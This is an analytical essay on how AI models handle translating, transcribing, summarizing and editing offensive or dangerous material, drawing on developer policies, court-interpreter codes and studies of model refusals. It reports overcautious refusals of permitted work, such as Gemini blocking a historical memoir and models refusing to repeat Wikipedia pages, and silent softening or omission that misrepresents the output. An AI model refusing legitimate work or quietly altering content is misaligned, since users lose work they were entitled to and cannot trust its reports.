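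It would be better for the answer to depend on how severe the harm could be. For most documents, a developer could accept that a few people will learn something new and misuse it, because the harm they could do is limited and many other people benefit. For instructions that could be used to kill thousands of people, giving a misuser even a little help is too much. OpenAI already has a category of content that models may not transform under any circumstances, and it could add working instructions for weapons of mass destruction to that category. Some researchers and content moderators would lose a useful service, but the model could still meet many of their needs by labeling the content or summarizing it without the steps.

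### When the output reaches other people

OpenAI compares what the user could do before and after the transformation, but the user may not be the person who reads the output. Someone who wants to distribute the German leaflet in Chicago can already read it, but a translation lets them reach the people they hope to persuade, who can't read German.

Many companies build products that automatically send text to OpenAI's models. OpenAI notes that in such products the model can't know whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what that person will see. A company might supply a document that none of its customers has, then publish the translation to all of them.

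This weakens the argument for the leaflet, but probably not enough to justify refusing, since most people who want it in English want to study it. The argument is weaker still for a fraudulent message that is already working in one country. A criminal who asks for it in six more languages fully understands the original, but each translation lets them defraud a new set of victims.

OpenAI leaves most of this to monitoring and usage policies, partly because a model rarely has information about how its output will be used. That is reasonable for a single request. But if a user asks for the same message in six languages, with a blank for the recipient's name, there is enough evidence to suspect a mass mailing.

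### Possession and permission

A model can't infer that users have a right to keep or use content just because they have it. A user may supply a stolen medical record, a colleague's private letters, or a sexual picture that a former partner has asked them to delete.

OpenAI tells models to assume that users have the necessary rights and permissions, because its terms of use prohibit violating other people's rights. The terms give OpenAI grounds to close an account, but they don't make the assumption true. Its second reason, that the model often lacks the context to decide, is more convincing. People wouldn't want a translation tool to demand proof of ownership before translating a letter from their grandmother.

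The assumption that the user has permission is hardest to defend when a third person's privacy is at stake. Sensitive personal data counts as restricted content, so the exception lifts the policy that would otherwise protect that person. If the model assumes permission and turns a stolen patient list into a searchable table, the patients bear the harm.

A sensible default would be to assume permission until the conversation gives a reason to doubt it. The model would format the alumni directory without asking questions, but it would decline to edit the sexual picture if the user mentioned that the person in it had withdrawn consent. The user would still have the picture, so possession alone can't explain why the model should stop.

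### When other tools could do the job

OpenAI points out that many tools that don't use advanced AI can encode, format, spell-check or translate a text. If a model refuses, the user can use one of those tools instead, so the refusal achieves little. This strengthens the case for helping, because a misuser's gain should be measured against their best alternative.

But the alternative may be much worse than the model. Suppose an older translation program garbles some of the quantities in the dangerous instructions, so that 7% of misusers succeed with its version and 11% with the model's. The model then raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, which is less than 10 but well above zero.

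The quality of the alternatives also matters for honest users. A historian who needs modern German translated has plenty of other options, so a refusal delays her by an afternoon at most. For an 18th-century Ottoman manuscript, she may have very few. The better the model is than the alternatives, the more a refusal hurts her and the more a translation could help a misuser. The memoir contains nothing to misuse, so the lack of alternatives is a strong reason to translate it.

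The argument that users could turn to another tool is also somewhat circular. If every developer permits a translation because the others do, the service remains available, even though each could honestly say that its own refusal would have made no difference. A single developer can't fix this by refusing, but several could by agreeing on a standard. Such an agreement might be worth the effort for weapons manuals, but clearly not for spell-checking.

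### Anthropic's and Google's approaches

In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how freely available information is against other considerations, such as severity and consent. OpenAI's exception relies less on weighing, and the model should comply once the user has supplied the content and the request meets the conditions.

The two companies also consider different facts. Anthropic considers whether information is freely available, meaning that more or less anyone can get it, while OpenAI considers whether the user has supplied it. A chemistry textbook may be freely available even if the user has never opened it, but a stolen patient list doesn't become freely available when a user uploads it. Anthropic's considerations count against helping with that list, because the data is not public and the patients never consented. Under OpenAI's exception, the model should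 assume that the user has permission.

Anthropic also doesn't treat low added harm as decisive. It would not want Claude to give instructions for dangerous gases just because they are available elsewhere. OpenAI reaches a similar result in the bomb example, but only because the user reveals what they intend to do.

For the memoir and the leaflet, both approaches should usually produce a translation. They are more likely to differ on the dangerous instructions. Claude could refuse because the severity outweighs the fact that the user already has the document, while a model following OpenAI's exception would first have to decide whether the request was "limited". Weighing severity directly is better here, unless the model exaggerates the danger of ordinary texts, in which case a firm rule in favor of transformation protects the historian better.

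The clearest evidence about Google is how its product behaved. Gemini's filter blocked sentences of the memoir that Tekgürler had supplied, and none of the filter's category scores depends on whether the user already has the text. A filter like this can block text that the company's written policy allows, so a developer that wants to let people translate what they already have must build that permission into its filters as well as its models.

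## Translating, transcribing and quoting other people's words

OpenAI defends its exception on the grounds that the user already has the material. Another reason to treat a translation differently from new writing is that the words are somebody else's. If a model translates the 1930s leaflet, the accusations in it are still the leaflet author's.

### Use and mention

"Vienna is in Austria" uses "Vienna" to talk about a city, while "'Vienna' has six letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. The same distinction applies to offensive speech. A man who shouts a slur at someone uses it, and a witness who tells the police what he shouted mentions it. Tekgürler, drawing on work by Gligoric and colleagues (2024), describes use as conveying a speaker's intent, and mention as quoting words or describing their properties.

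Tekgürler considers it debatable whether a translation counts as a mention, though the two clearly have a lot in common. Part of the difficulty is that a translation, unlike a quotation, usually has no quotation marks. An English translation of the leaflet, read on its own, looks just like a leaflet originally written in English.

Still, a translator doesn't normally speak in their own voice. If the leaflet falsely blames a minority for unemployment, its author has made a false claim, but someone who translates it accurately hasn't. The translator is responsible for translation errors, such as writing "inflation" where the author wrote "unemployment".

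Court interpreters are the clearest example of people who convey a claim without making it, because they speak in the first person for somebody else. An interpreter who says "I saw him take the money" isn't claiming to have seen anything. When interpreters need to speak for themselves, the Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) suggests wording such as "Your Honor, may the interpreter clarify a matter", which reserves "I" for the witness.

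Mentioning words instead of using them removes only some of the possible harm. Dangerous instructions work just as well inside quotation marks, and a copy of the sexual picture exposes the person in it even if it is labeled as evidence. The distinction matters most for the leaflet and the memoir, where the worry is largely about someone sincerely saying these things. For example, Osman Agha calls people infidels, and a translator who keeps the word is only reporting how an Ottoman writer spoke of them in 1724.

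### What courts require of interpreters

Court interpreters have very little freedom to leave things out. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) requires them to interpret every spoken statement, even if it seems obscene, rambling or incoherent. Rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2024) contain nearly the same sentence. In one of Nevada's examples, a defendant loses his temper and shouts obscenities at a witness. The interpreter, who works alongside the defense, has to interpret all of it for the court, even though it won't help the defendant.

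These rules mention obscene speech but not hateful speech, though the phrase "every statement" covers both. In a trial for a racist assault, what the defendant shouted may be the best evidence of his motive, and an interpreter who softened it could change the verdict.

California and Nevada give the same two reasons for being so strict, which are that people who don't speak English should be on an equal footing with people who do, and that the English record should reflect exactly what a witness said. The judge and jury rely entirely on the interpreter's version when they decide whom to believe, so a California interpreter has to keep the hesitation in "I, I, I didn't see it" and may not turn "uh-huh" into "yes".

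Court interpreters may not add anything either. In California, they don't convert kilometers to miles, and if a word could have two meanings, they tell the court instead of choosing one. OpenAI's ban on clarifying dangerous instructions places much the same limit on a model, although its purpose is to limit harm rather than to protect testimony.

Nevada Courts expect interpreters to tell the presiding judge about any personal bias, including bias about the subject of the case. Interpreters who learn of imminent harm to someone should also tell a judge. An interpreter who finds the material unbearable, or fears that someone will be harmed, can therefore speak to a judge but can't quietly change the words.

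### Where the comparison with a model breaks down

A court interpreter knows who is listening and why. The judge controls what the jury hears, and the opposing lawyer can respond to it. But a model may receive only four paragraphs of German and the words "translate this", with no way to tell whether the translation is for a trial, a seminar or a leaflet campaign.

Professional interpreters can be less strict outside court. An interpreter who works in medical and community settings, commenting on the blog post *Interpreting Profanity in Court* (2017), calls the courtroom rule clear-cut but sees more gray areas elsewhere. The interpreter once left out one or two swear words between a belligerent patient and an agitated doctor, reasoning that some encounters would otherwise break down. Translators can also turn down work, and the code that Chu and colleagues cite tells them to do so with harmful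 material.

One of the courts' reasons applies to models anyway. People who can't read the original can't see what is missing from a translation. A user can easily delete an insult from a complete version, but if the model has left it out, she can't restore it because she doesn't know it was there. When the setting is unknown, a model should therefore translate in full or note what it has left out. For the historian's student, a silently toned-down leaflet would be worse than a refusal, because the student would think 1930s propaganda was milder than it was.

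Court interpreters are allowed to translate even the vilest testimony, and can do so with a clear conscience, because a court has already decided that the people present need to hear it. The same permission is harder to justify for an AI model translating a leaflet that a stranger pastes into a chat window, because nobody has decided that anyone needs to read it.

Nevada's interpreters convey a speaker's emotion in a slightly weaker form, so they don't weep when a witness weeps. Models that speak aloud could also do this, for example by translating every word of a recorded hate speech without imitating the speaker's fury.

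### The Ottoman memoir

Tekgürler's study is the most detailed evidence of what happens when a system treats translating a statement as if it were making one. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to translate 208 sentences of the memoir on the first attempt. When Tekgürler sent them again with the same prompt, it translated 34, which suggests that some of the first failures were due to chance. The other 174, or 23% of the memoir, remained untranslated.

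The cause might have been the language, since Gemini had probably seen little Ottoman Turkish in training. To check, Tekgürler repeated the test with a published German translation of the same memoir. Gemini left 328 of 1,699 sentences untranslated (19%). The filter had flagged all but one of them, in a broadly similar mix of categories, so the content is the more likely explanation. (Tekgürler's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but the counts in the paper are the 19% and 23% reported here.)

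Half of the 174 Ottoman sentences were blocked for harassment, either alone or together with hate speech. Blocks that combined harassment, hate speech and dangerous content were more common near the beginning of the memoir, where Osman Agha becomes a prisoner, and near the end, where he escapes in disguise. Blocks for sexual content clustered around his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman. The machine translation would have left out parts of the story that most interest a historian of captivity.

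The filter blocked a sentence in which a speaker confronts someone over the sexual assault of a young woman, rating the sentence as highly severe sexually explicit content. Tekgürler objects that an account of an assault isn't sexually explicit material. The filter's mistake seems similar to treating a witness's report of an offense as the offense itself.

A more worrying failure occurred after Tekgürler switched the filter off. Asked to translate one Turkish sentence in which a 15-year-old girl reports that she was sexually assaulted, Gemini still didn't do it. A developer has good reason to block sexual material about minors, which could justify leaving one passage of the memoir untranslated, but not refusing to translate a girl's own report of a crime. A court interpreter would have to translate that report, and OpenAI's otherwise total ban allows it.

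The study is limited because Tekgürler tested only one model, which is now old, and sent it one sentence at a time. A system that saw the whole chapter might have recognized the text as a historical memoir, although a filter that scores only content categories might still have blocked it.

The blocks also deprived historians of a relatively good translator. Tekgürler scored 11 systems by how closely their wording matched the published English translation, and Gemini 1.5 came second to Claude Sonnet 3.7 on one standard measure. Tekgürler notes that mistranslations tend to stand out, but some users might miss a refusal in a long document if their software moves on to the next sentence after an error.

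### Transcribing a document and translating a swear word

In *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI 'censorship'*, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson report that Gemini Advanced stopped halfway through digitizing a Nazi German document and displayed a message that it couldn't complete the task. They give no date and don't identify the document, so it is hard to know whether the model refused because of the content or failed because of the length or the scan.

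Refusing to transcribe a document because of its content is harder to defend than refusing to translate it. A transcription gives the user the same words in the same language, in a searchable form. It may help people who can't read old typefaces or handwriting, but it makes the document readable to far fewer new people than a translation would.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller but clearer failure. They trained a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples that each pair a harmful question with the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. On a separate set of test questions, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average score on three reasoning tests also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%.

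The researchers then asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Before the training, the model gave the word and explained that it was vulgar. Afterwards, it declined because many cultures consider the word offensive. That would be a reason not to swear at someone, but the user was asking what a word means, as people do with a dictionary.

This is one example from a research model, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen. But Huang and colleagues describe the original answer as a violation of the safety rule, and the refusal is labeled "harmless". A developer who relied on that label would reward the model for confusing mention with use.

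### Asking a model to repeat a page

Repeating a text word for word is an even simpler task than translating it, because nothing changes. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system, AI Watchman, that tests models on this task. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, put "repeat after me:" in front of each, and sent them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek roughly every two weeks. They also sent DeepSeek a Chinese version of each page, and ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

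Average refusal rates were low, ranging from 1.2% to 3.9%, but Wikipedia's articles are public and mostly neutral in tone, so there is hardly ever a good reason to refuse to repeat one. GPT-5 repeated the articles on capital punishment in general and in the United States, but declined to repeat the one on Indonesia because of its "graphic descriptions of violence", which the user had just supplied.

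In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the page rather than its content. Dai and colleagues later retried such pages after shortening them to 19,000 characters, but some were still refused as too long. They doubt that length was always the real reason, since the same models repeated longer pages. On the other hand, their refusal rates leave out replies that failed to repeat the text but didn't openly refuse, which are the worst kind by a court interpreter's standards.

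Because the system keeps running, it can also detect unannounced changes. GPT-4.1's refusals of pages related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion drugs by mail. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and Dai and colleagues present these changes as leads for further investigation. But the changes show that a historian who tests a model in July can't be sure it will complete the same job in September.

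### The leaflet under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids hateful content that targets protected groups, including slurs and demeaning or dehumanizing language. It allows a model to refer to or depict such content objectively in a critical, analytical or educational context, as long as the response doesn't endorse it.

It is not entirely clear how this rule combines with the transformation exception. OpenAI lists the rule under sensitive content, which the exception covers, so on the most natural reading a model may translate the leaflet without adding anything. But the only examples of sensitive content given there are erotica and gore, and the exception leaves all policies on other kinds of content in force. A cautious model could treat the ban on hateful content as one of those policies, and would then need critical context before translating the leaflet.

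Would a bare translation meet that condition? OpenAI's closest example concerns a user who asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. The answer OpenAI approves quotes one line from a 1930s leaflet, labels it as extremist propaganda and explains that the language is dehumanizing. The answer it rejects quotes the same line and adds only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s.

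So a date isn't enough, and neither is an educational purpose in the user's request, because both answers respond to the same request. If this standard applies to translations, a bare translation of the leaflet fails it. But the historian supplies the leaflet and hasn't asked for an explanation, whereas in OpenAI's example the model chooses the quotation itself. OpenAI may well want a different answer in her case, but the example doesn't show whether it does.

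A translator's note would satisfy either reading. Above the translation, the model could write: "This is a German propaganda leaflet from the 1930s. It repeatedly compares a minority to vermin, which presents them as less than human." This makes clear who is speaking without changing the leaflet's words. The note should stay separate from the translation, like an interpreter's remarks in court, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the original.

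The note would be a nuisance to, for example, an archive translating 400 leaflets for a catalog, particularly if the catalog already explains what they are. A model could drop the note when such a user asks under the natural reading of the rules, but not under the cautious one, so OpenAI has good reason to say which reading it intends.

Adding a disclaimer doesn't make it acceptable for a model to write new propaganda. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the terrorist group ISIS, and the model says that it doesn't endorse the group's views before writing one. OpenAI rejects this answer "even with a disclaimer". The model would have composed the appeal itself rather than quoted someone else's.

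### The case against always translating

Anyone can delete a note, and it doesn't limit who reads the translation. Suppose somebody plans to put copies of the leaflet through 2,000 doors in an American town, and only 20 of those households can read German. The German version could influence people in those 20 homes, while an English version could reach all 2,000. Nearly all the harm would depend on the translation, even though the translator didn't invent any of the accusations.

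The use–mention distinction doesn't answer this objection. Although the model only mentions the leaflet's claims, its translation lets the person who delivers the leaflet use them. A court interpreter rarely has this problem, because the audience is already in the courtroom and a judge is in charge.

The objection is much stronger for recruitment material from an active extremist group, which can still take in new members, than for a leaflet from the 1930s, whose references and grievances have dated. But journalists, researchers and content moderators also have the most urgent need to understand such current material, so refusing every translation would hinder those trying to stop the group.

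Whether translating a propaganda leaflet is scholarship or spreading propaganda depends on what the translation is for. A scholar wants evidence about the people who wrote and read the leaflet, so the printer's name, the date and the obsolete slang are useful. Someone who wants to persuade the neighbors has no use for these details and would prefer a text that sounds current and names a local target. The wording of a request often shows which kind of translation the user wants.

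| Request | What it suggests | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the scanned leaflet in German | The user wants a searchable copy | Transcribe it |
| Translate all of it, including the date and printer's name | The user wants to know what people read | Translate it, with a short note |
| Translate it and leave out anything that shows its age | The user may want it to pass as new | Offer a complete translation instead |
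| Translate it, but aim it at a minority in the user's city | The user wants a new attack | Decline |
| Turn it into slogans for social media in four languages | The user wants to reach many readers | Decline |

The last two requests also fall outside the transformation exception because the model would have to add hateful material the user didn't supply or rework the leaflet into new propaganda.

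A careful distributor could avoid all of these signs by asking for a plain, complete translation and cutting off the date afterwards. The model can't prevent this by questioning every user, and OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. A model may still ask who will read the translation, as many translators do, because the answer affects the choice of words. An answer such as "everyone on my street" would also suggest that the user plans to distribute it.

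Some people will misuse translations, and for the 1930s leaflet that risk is worth accepting. For a current recruitment pamphlet, a model could translate the arguments but leave out the parts that help someone join, such as a contact address or a payment link. It should mark each gap, for example with "[contact address omitted]". A researcher could still study how the group tries to persuade people, while a recruiter would at least have to restore the missing details.

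## Summarizing and editing: what the model adds or leaves out

A translator chooses words, but the author has already decided what the text covers and in what order. Someone who cuts forty pages to one must decide which details to leave out, and an editor can keep every fact and still change how effective the text is. A model therefore contributes more to the result when it summarizes or edits than when it translates.

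A model that shortens "The author blames the minority for unemployment" to "The minority caused unemployment" drops the attribution and makes the accusation itself.

### Three summaries of the same instructions

Suppose the dangerous instructions fill 4 pages of a 40-page document, and the other 36 contain the author's grievances and anecdotes.

A reader learns little from a one-line summary except that the document explains how to make something dangerous. A 150-word abstract could add the intended audience and how much of the document is practical, which is roughly what a content moderator needs. An ordered list of the steps might also take 150 words, but someone could follow it to make the dangerous thing.

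The list could be more dangerous than the document, although it contains less, because someone working from the original has to find the right four pages and put scattered remarks in order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 6% of misusers succeed with the original and 11% with the list. The list then raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, although the user already had every fact in it.

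OpenAI's transformation exception covers summaries without distinguishing between these three. But its ban on refining dangerous details should rule out the ordered list, because picking out the working parts and putting them in order makes the instructions easier to carry out.

A filter that reads only the input may miss harmful passages in a long document. Chu and colleagues found that mixing harmful passages into longer harmless text lowered the detection rates of four outside filters by at least 25 percentage points. A summary can pull those passages back out, so a developer needs to check the summary as well as the document.

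Their main experiment can't show how often models do this. On average, the nine models produced harmful output for 40% of the texts they were asked to summarize and 51% of those they were asked to translate, but the texts averaged only about 311 tokens (a couple of hundred words), so the models had little to leave out and no buried details to extract.

Details that are harmless separately can also become harmful when a model selects and combines them. If a user supplies 900 messages from a colleague and asks for everything they reveal about her health, the model compiles a file that didn't exist before, even if no single message revealed much. Similarly, someone who asks for the ten most convincing arguments in a long hateful book is asking for something close to a new propaganda leaflet.

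### A scale of edits

Edits range from fixing a typo to writing what the author left out. The answers below assume that the user has given no sign of a harmful purpose.

| Edit | What the model changes | 1930s leaflet | Dangerous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Letters | Correct it | Correct it, except in names and quantities |
| Grammar | Sentence structure | Correct it | Correct it only where the meaning is already clear |
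| Clarity | How easily a reader can follow the text | Explain unclear passages in a separate note | Decline |
| Persuasiveness | How strongly the text appeals to readers | Decline | Usually decline, though it adds little danger |
| Correction of errors | Whether the claims or steps are right | List the errors in a separate note | Decline |
| Completion | What the text contains | Decline | Decline |

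A model becomes a contributor when its edit makes the text better at doing harm. The leaflet works by persuading people, so a more vivid opening sentence makes it more harmful even if the accusations stay the same. The style of the dangerous instructions hardly matters, but a clearer sentence could turn a failed attempt into a successful one. It therefore takes less editing to make the model a contributor to the instructions than to the leaflet.

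The amount of text changed is a poor guide to how much harm an edit could do. Correcting one wrong quantity may change only a single digit, but it could do more harm than rewriting every sentence around it.

Researchers and developers already draw parts of this line. Maskey and colleagues classify as harmful a request to "persuasively" rewrite a call for bombing civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's rule on illicit behavior bars "improvements to user-provided plans", which would cover clarifying or correcting a plan as well as completing it.

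Even a spelling correction contributes slightly, because a leaflet without mistakes looks more respectable. But the spell-checker in any word processor would make the same correction, and a historian preparing a searchable edition may need it.

Correcting factual errors is harder to classify. If the leaflet misstates an unemployment figure, a historian wants the wrong figure left in the text and the right one in a note, because the mistake is part of the evidence. Someone who plans to print the leaflet wants the figure corrected in the text. A separate list of errors gives the historian what they need but is little help to the printer, who would still have to edit the text to make the leaflet more credible.

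Filling in what a text leaves out can do damage even when the text is harmless. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argues that what Holocaust survivors withhold is part of their testimony, so a system that invents the missing parts replaces their memory instead of preserving it. If a page of Osman Agha's memoir had a hole in it, a model could reasonably suggest the lost word, but it should put the suggestion in brackets, as editors of old manuscripts do.

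### Grammar edits that change the meaning

The scale assumes that a model asked to fix grammar will change nothing else. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave each essay to three models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku) with one of five instructions: improve it generally, make minimal edits, fix the grammar, complete it or expand it. They compared the results with the students' own second drafts.

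Completing and expanding changed the meaning most, but grammar edits and minimal edits also changed it considerably. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Asked to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps".

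Minimal edits also cut the number of pronouns by 31–56% and raised the number of adjectives by 40–87%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. Fewer pronouns and more adjectives make the writing less personal, which would be a serious loss in a memoir.

The models also received an expert's comments on each essay. Some of these comments were about content, so the models may have been following them when they changed more than the grammar. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the researchers left the comments out.

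A model allowed to correct commas could therefore strengthen or weaken the leaflet's argument without being asked. Returning a list of changes with the corrected text would help, since a user can check twelve corrections much faster than she can compare two versions of a page.

Chu and colleagues' results suggest that models don't distinguish sharply between polishing a harmful text and adding to it. Averaged across the nine models, requests to polish the texts produced harmful output for 32% of them, and requests to "complement and extend" them did so for 27%. If the models had followed a rule like OpenAI's, the gap should have been much wider. However, a model that polished a hateful paragraph into a polite one would lower the polishing figure without refusing anything.

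### Omissions the user can't see

A model that silently leaves something out of a summary because of its content is partially refusing, as it would be in a translation, but the omission is harder to detect. A bilingual reader can compare a translation with the original sentence by sentence. A summary is supposed to leave out most of the text, so a reader can't tell whether a detail is missing because of its content or because it seemed unimportant.

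Paraphrasing is easier to study because a paraphrase should keep everything. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times. It openly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, about one in 300.

Ten linguistics experts then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Of the sentences they rated derogatory, 59% became informal or polite when paraphrased. Of those they rated taboo, the most offensive category, 84% became milder. In one example, the model replaced an anti-gay slur with "individual".

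Anyone who counted only refusals would conclude that this model almost always does what it is asked. The instruction was only "paraphrase the following sentence", though, and many people would be glad to have the slur removed. A historian studying the slur would want it kept, but she would get the same milder sentence as everyone else.

In the best-known example of a summary omitting a harrowing detail, Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarize Holocaust survivors' testimonies recorded in 1995. One survivor, Luisa D., was seven during the Holocaust. ChatGPT left out that her mother had cut her own finger to give her dying child a few drops of blood. According to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, a press release about the study, Burzlaff concludes that AI can't yet capture human suffering.

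A safety rule could explain the omission, since the passage involves blood, self-injury and a dying child, but Burzlaff's test doesn't show that one was responsible. The model may have learned to avoid graphic material. It may also be more likely to include what many testimonies have in common, such as hunger and deportation, than something that happened in only one family.

A test with a gentler text supports the second explanation. The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* (2026) describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to summarize the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a debate between a Greek king and a monk. All three left out a female follower, the only woman in that book who appears on her own. No obvious safety rule would exclude her. When later asked to list everything important its summary had missed, Copilot left her out again, so asking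 a model what it omitted is not a reliable check.

The same article has an example that does look like avoidance. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to write a poem about a *porne*, an ancient Greek sex worker, but wrote one about a *hetaira*, another kind of sex worker, that presented her only as an entertainer. A student would learn something misleading about ancient Greece from the poem, whereas she would at least know from the refusal that the subject was sensitive.

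These are single examples, and neither shows why the summary of Luisa D.'s testimony left out the blood. A better test would replace the blood with an equally unusual but gentle detail, such as a song the mother sang, and summarize both versions many times. If the summaries kept the song much more often than the blood, avoidance would be the more likely cause. The reader loses the same detail either way, but a developer needs to know the cause to decide whether to change the safety training or how the model judges importance.

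### Is a softened summary better than a refusal?

A model can usually soften a summary if it says what it has softened. It could summarize Luisa D.'s testimony and add, "I have left out a graphic passage about how her mother tried to keep a child alive." A teacher choosing material for 12-year-olds might prefer this version, and anyone who wants the passage can ask for it or open the transcript. If the model refused, neither reader would get a summary.

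The same approach works for the dangerous instructions. The model can write, "Pages 12 to 15 contain a procedure, which I have not summarized." That is enough for a moderator to act on, and someone who has the document and wants to misuse it could have found those pages anyway.

The strongest objection to a softened summary, even one with a warning, is that the missing detail may be what matters most. Burzlaff argues that historians have to preserve what is fractured and unresolved in testimony, and a tidy summary smooths that over even if it carries a warning. That is a good reason not to soften the testimony, since nothing in it is dangerous, but it is a reason to prefer a refusal only when the softened part is what the user asked about. If the user asks what the mother did, a vague answer about a mother's sacrifice is worse than "I won't describe that", because it looks like an answer.

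As with translation, softening a summary without saying so is worse than refusing to write it. Suppose a historian preparing a lecture asks for summaries of 40 testimonies. She can read the ones the model refuses to summarize herself, even if there are six of them. But if the model softens six without telling her, she has to read all 40 to find them. She probably won't, because she asked for summaries to avoid that reading, and the softened versions will go into her lecture.

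A model can't usefully list everything that a summary leaves out. It only needs to mention what it would have included if the material had been less graphic, offensive or dangerous. A model may not always be able to identify why it dropped something, as Copilot's second attempt suggests, so developers can't rely on these notes alone and should measure how often summaries omit each kind of detail.

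### Copyright reverses the usual order

Staying close to the source is a problem in copyright law, although it has so far counted in a model's favor because the model adds little of its own. Article 8 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the exclusive right to make or authorize translations of their works. But someone who summarizes a book's facts and ideas in new words often needs no permission, because copyright protects only the way an author expresses them.

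An adviser to the European Union's highest court applied this distinction to Google's Gemini. According to Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026), he said that publishers have no protection for the "mere facts" in their articles, but that Gemini may infringe their rights if it recognizably reuses an article's form of expression. His opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule.

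Detailed summaries carry more copyright risk. In October 2025, New York judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's summaries of their books, including novels by George R.R. Martin. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes his finding that one summary conveyed the feel of the original by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* explains that copying can include taking an author's original selection and arrangement of a work's elements.

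News publishers won a similar ruling two weeks later against the AI company Cohere, which had argued that its summaries only restated facts in new words. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog, reports that the judge considered 75 examples of Cohere's output, 50 of which were articles copied word for word, and let the publishers' claim over "substitutive summaries" proceed.

Both rulings allowed the claims to continue, but neither decided that a summary infringes. The OpenAI case had reached summary judgment by October 2026, when the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Sag calls Stein's decision an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction, and worries about what it would mean for Wikipedia.

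A one-line gist is the safest summary of a novel, as it is of dangerous instructions, and the risk grows as the model reproduces more of the original's choice and order of material. A developer worried about copyright could coherently have its model summarize a recent novel in a paragraph but decline to translate a chapter, even if the chapter contains nothing harmful. Copyright wouldn't justify refusing to translate Osman Agha's memoir, which he wrote in 1724.

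## Why a picture and a description may deserve different answers

Suppose a teacher asks a model for a paragraph about the Austrian officers in Osman Agha's memoir who shot their own soldiers, and then for a picture of the same scene. The model has to create something new both times, so any good reason to write the paragraph but refuse to draw the picture has to come from the medium.

People commonly give four reasons for being stricter with pictures. A realistic picture can pass for evidence, a sexual picture wrongs the person it shows, a picture can shock people who didn't choose to look, and the law treats pictures differently. None applies to every picture. It also matters whether the model draws a new picture, edits a photograph or captions one, because a caption is text.

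### Pictures that pass for evidence

Anyone can write "the mayor took a bribe", so the sentence proves very little. A realistic image of the mayor accepting an envelope looks like proof, even though a model can make one in seconds. OpenAI warns in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events.

An AI model has good reason to refuse a photorealistic picture of soldiers shooting prisoners in an ongoing war, because people might believe it's real and retaliate. That reason doesn't apply to Osman Agha's scene. He was a prisoner in the 17th century, before photography, so nobody would mistake the picture for a photograph of the event.

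A model can often avoid this risk by changing the style. An ink drawing of a recent massacre can show what a witness described without looking like proof that it happened. The rules OpenAI published for its image generator in March 2025 partly follow this approach. They generally allow violence in artistic and fictional settings but are meant to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts".

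Text can also pass for evidence. A forged email or hospital letter can ruin someone as thoroughly as a forged photograph, so a model that refuses to fake the photograph to prevent that harm should also refuse to fake the letter. But a picture can make a forgery more convincing, as with the 1930s leaflet. The text of a newly invented leaflet looks like a model's writing when it appears in a chat window, but an image of the same words on yellowed, creased paper could fool an archivist.

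Labels help a little. OpenAI adds data about an image's origin to the file and now also uses an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. A newspaper's picture editor can check for these, but someone scrolling past the picture on a phone probably won't.

### Sexual pictures of real people

When colleagues pass around a fake naked picture of a woman, they wrong her even if they all know it is fake, because they are using her face for a sexual purpose she never agreed to. So a label saying "made with AI" wouldn't be much comfort to her.

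Turning a staff photograph into a sexual picture wrongs the person in it, which is a strong reason to refuse. That reason doesn't apply to a sexual picture of an invented adult, because no real person is wronged. A developer might have other reasons to refuse, such as keeping explicit material away from teenagers, but most of those would also apply to an explicit story.

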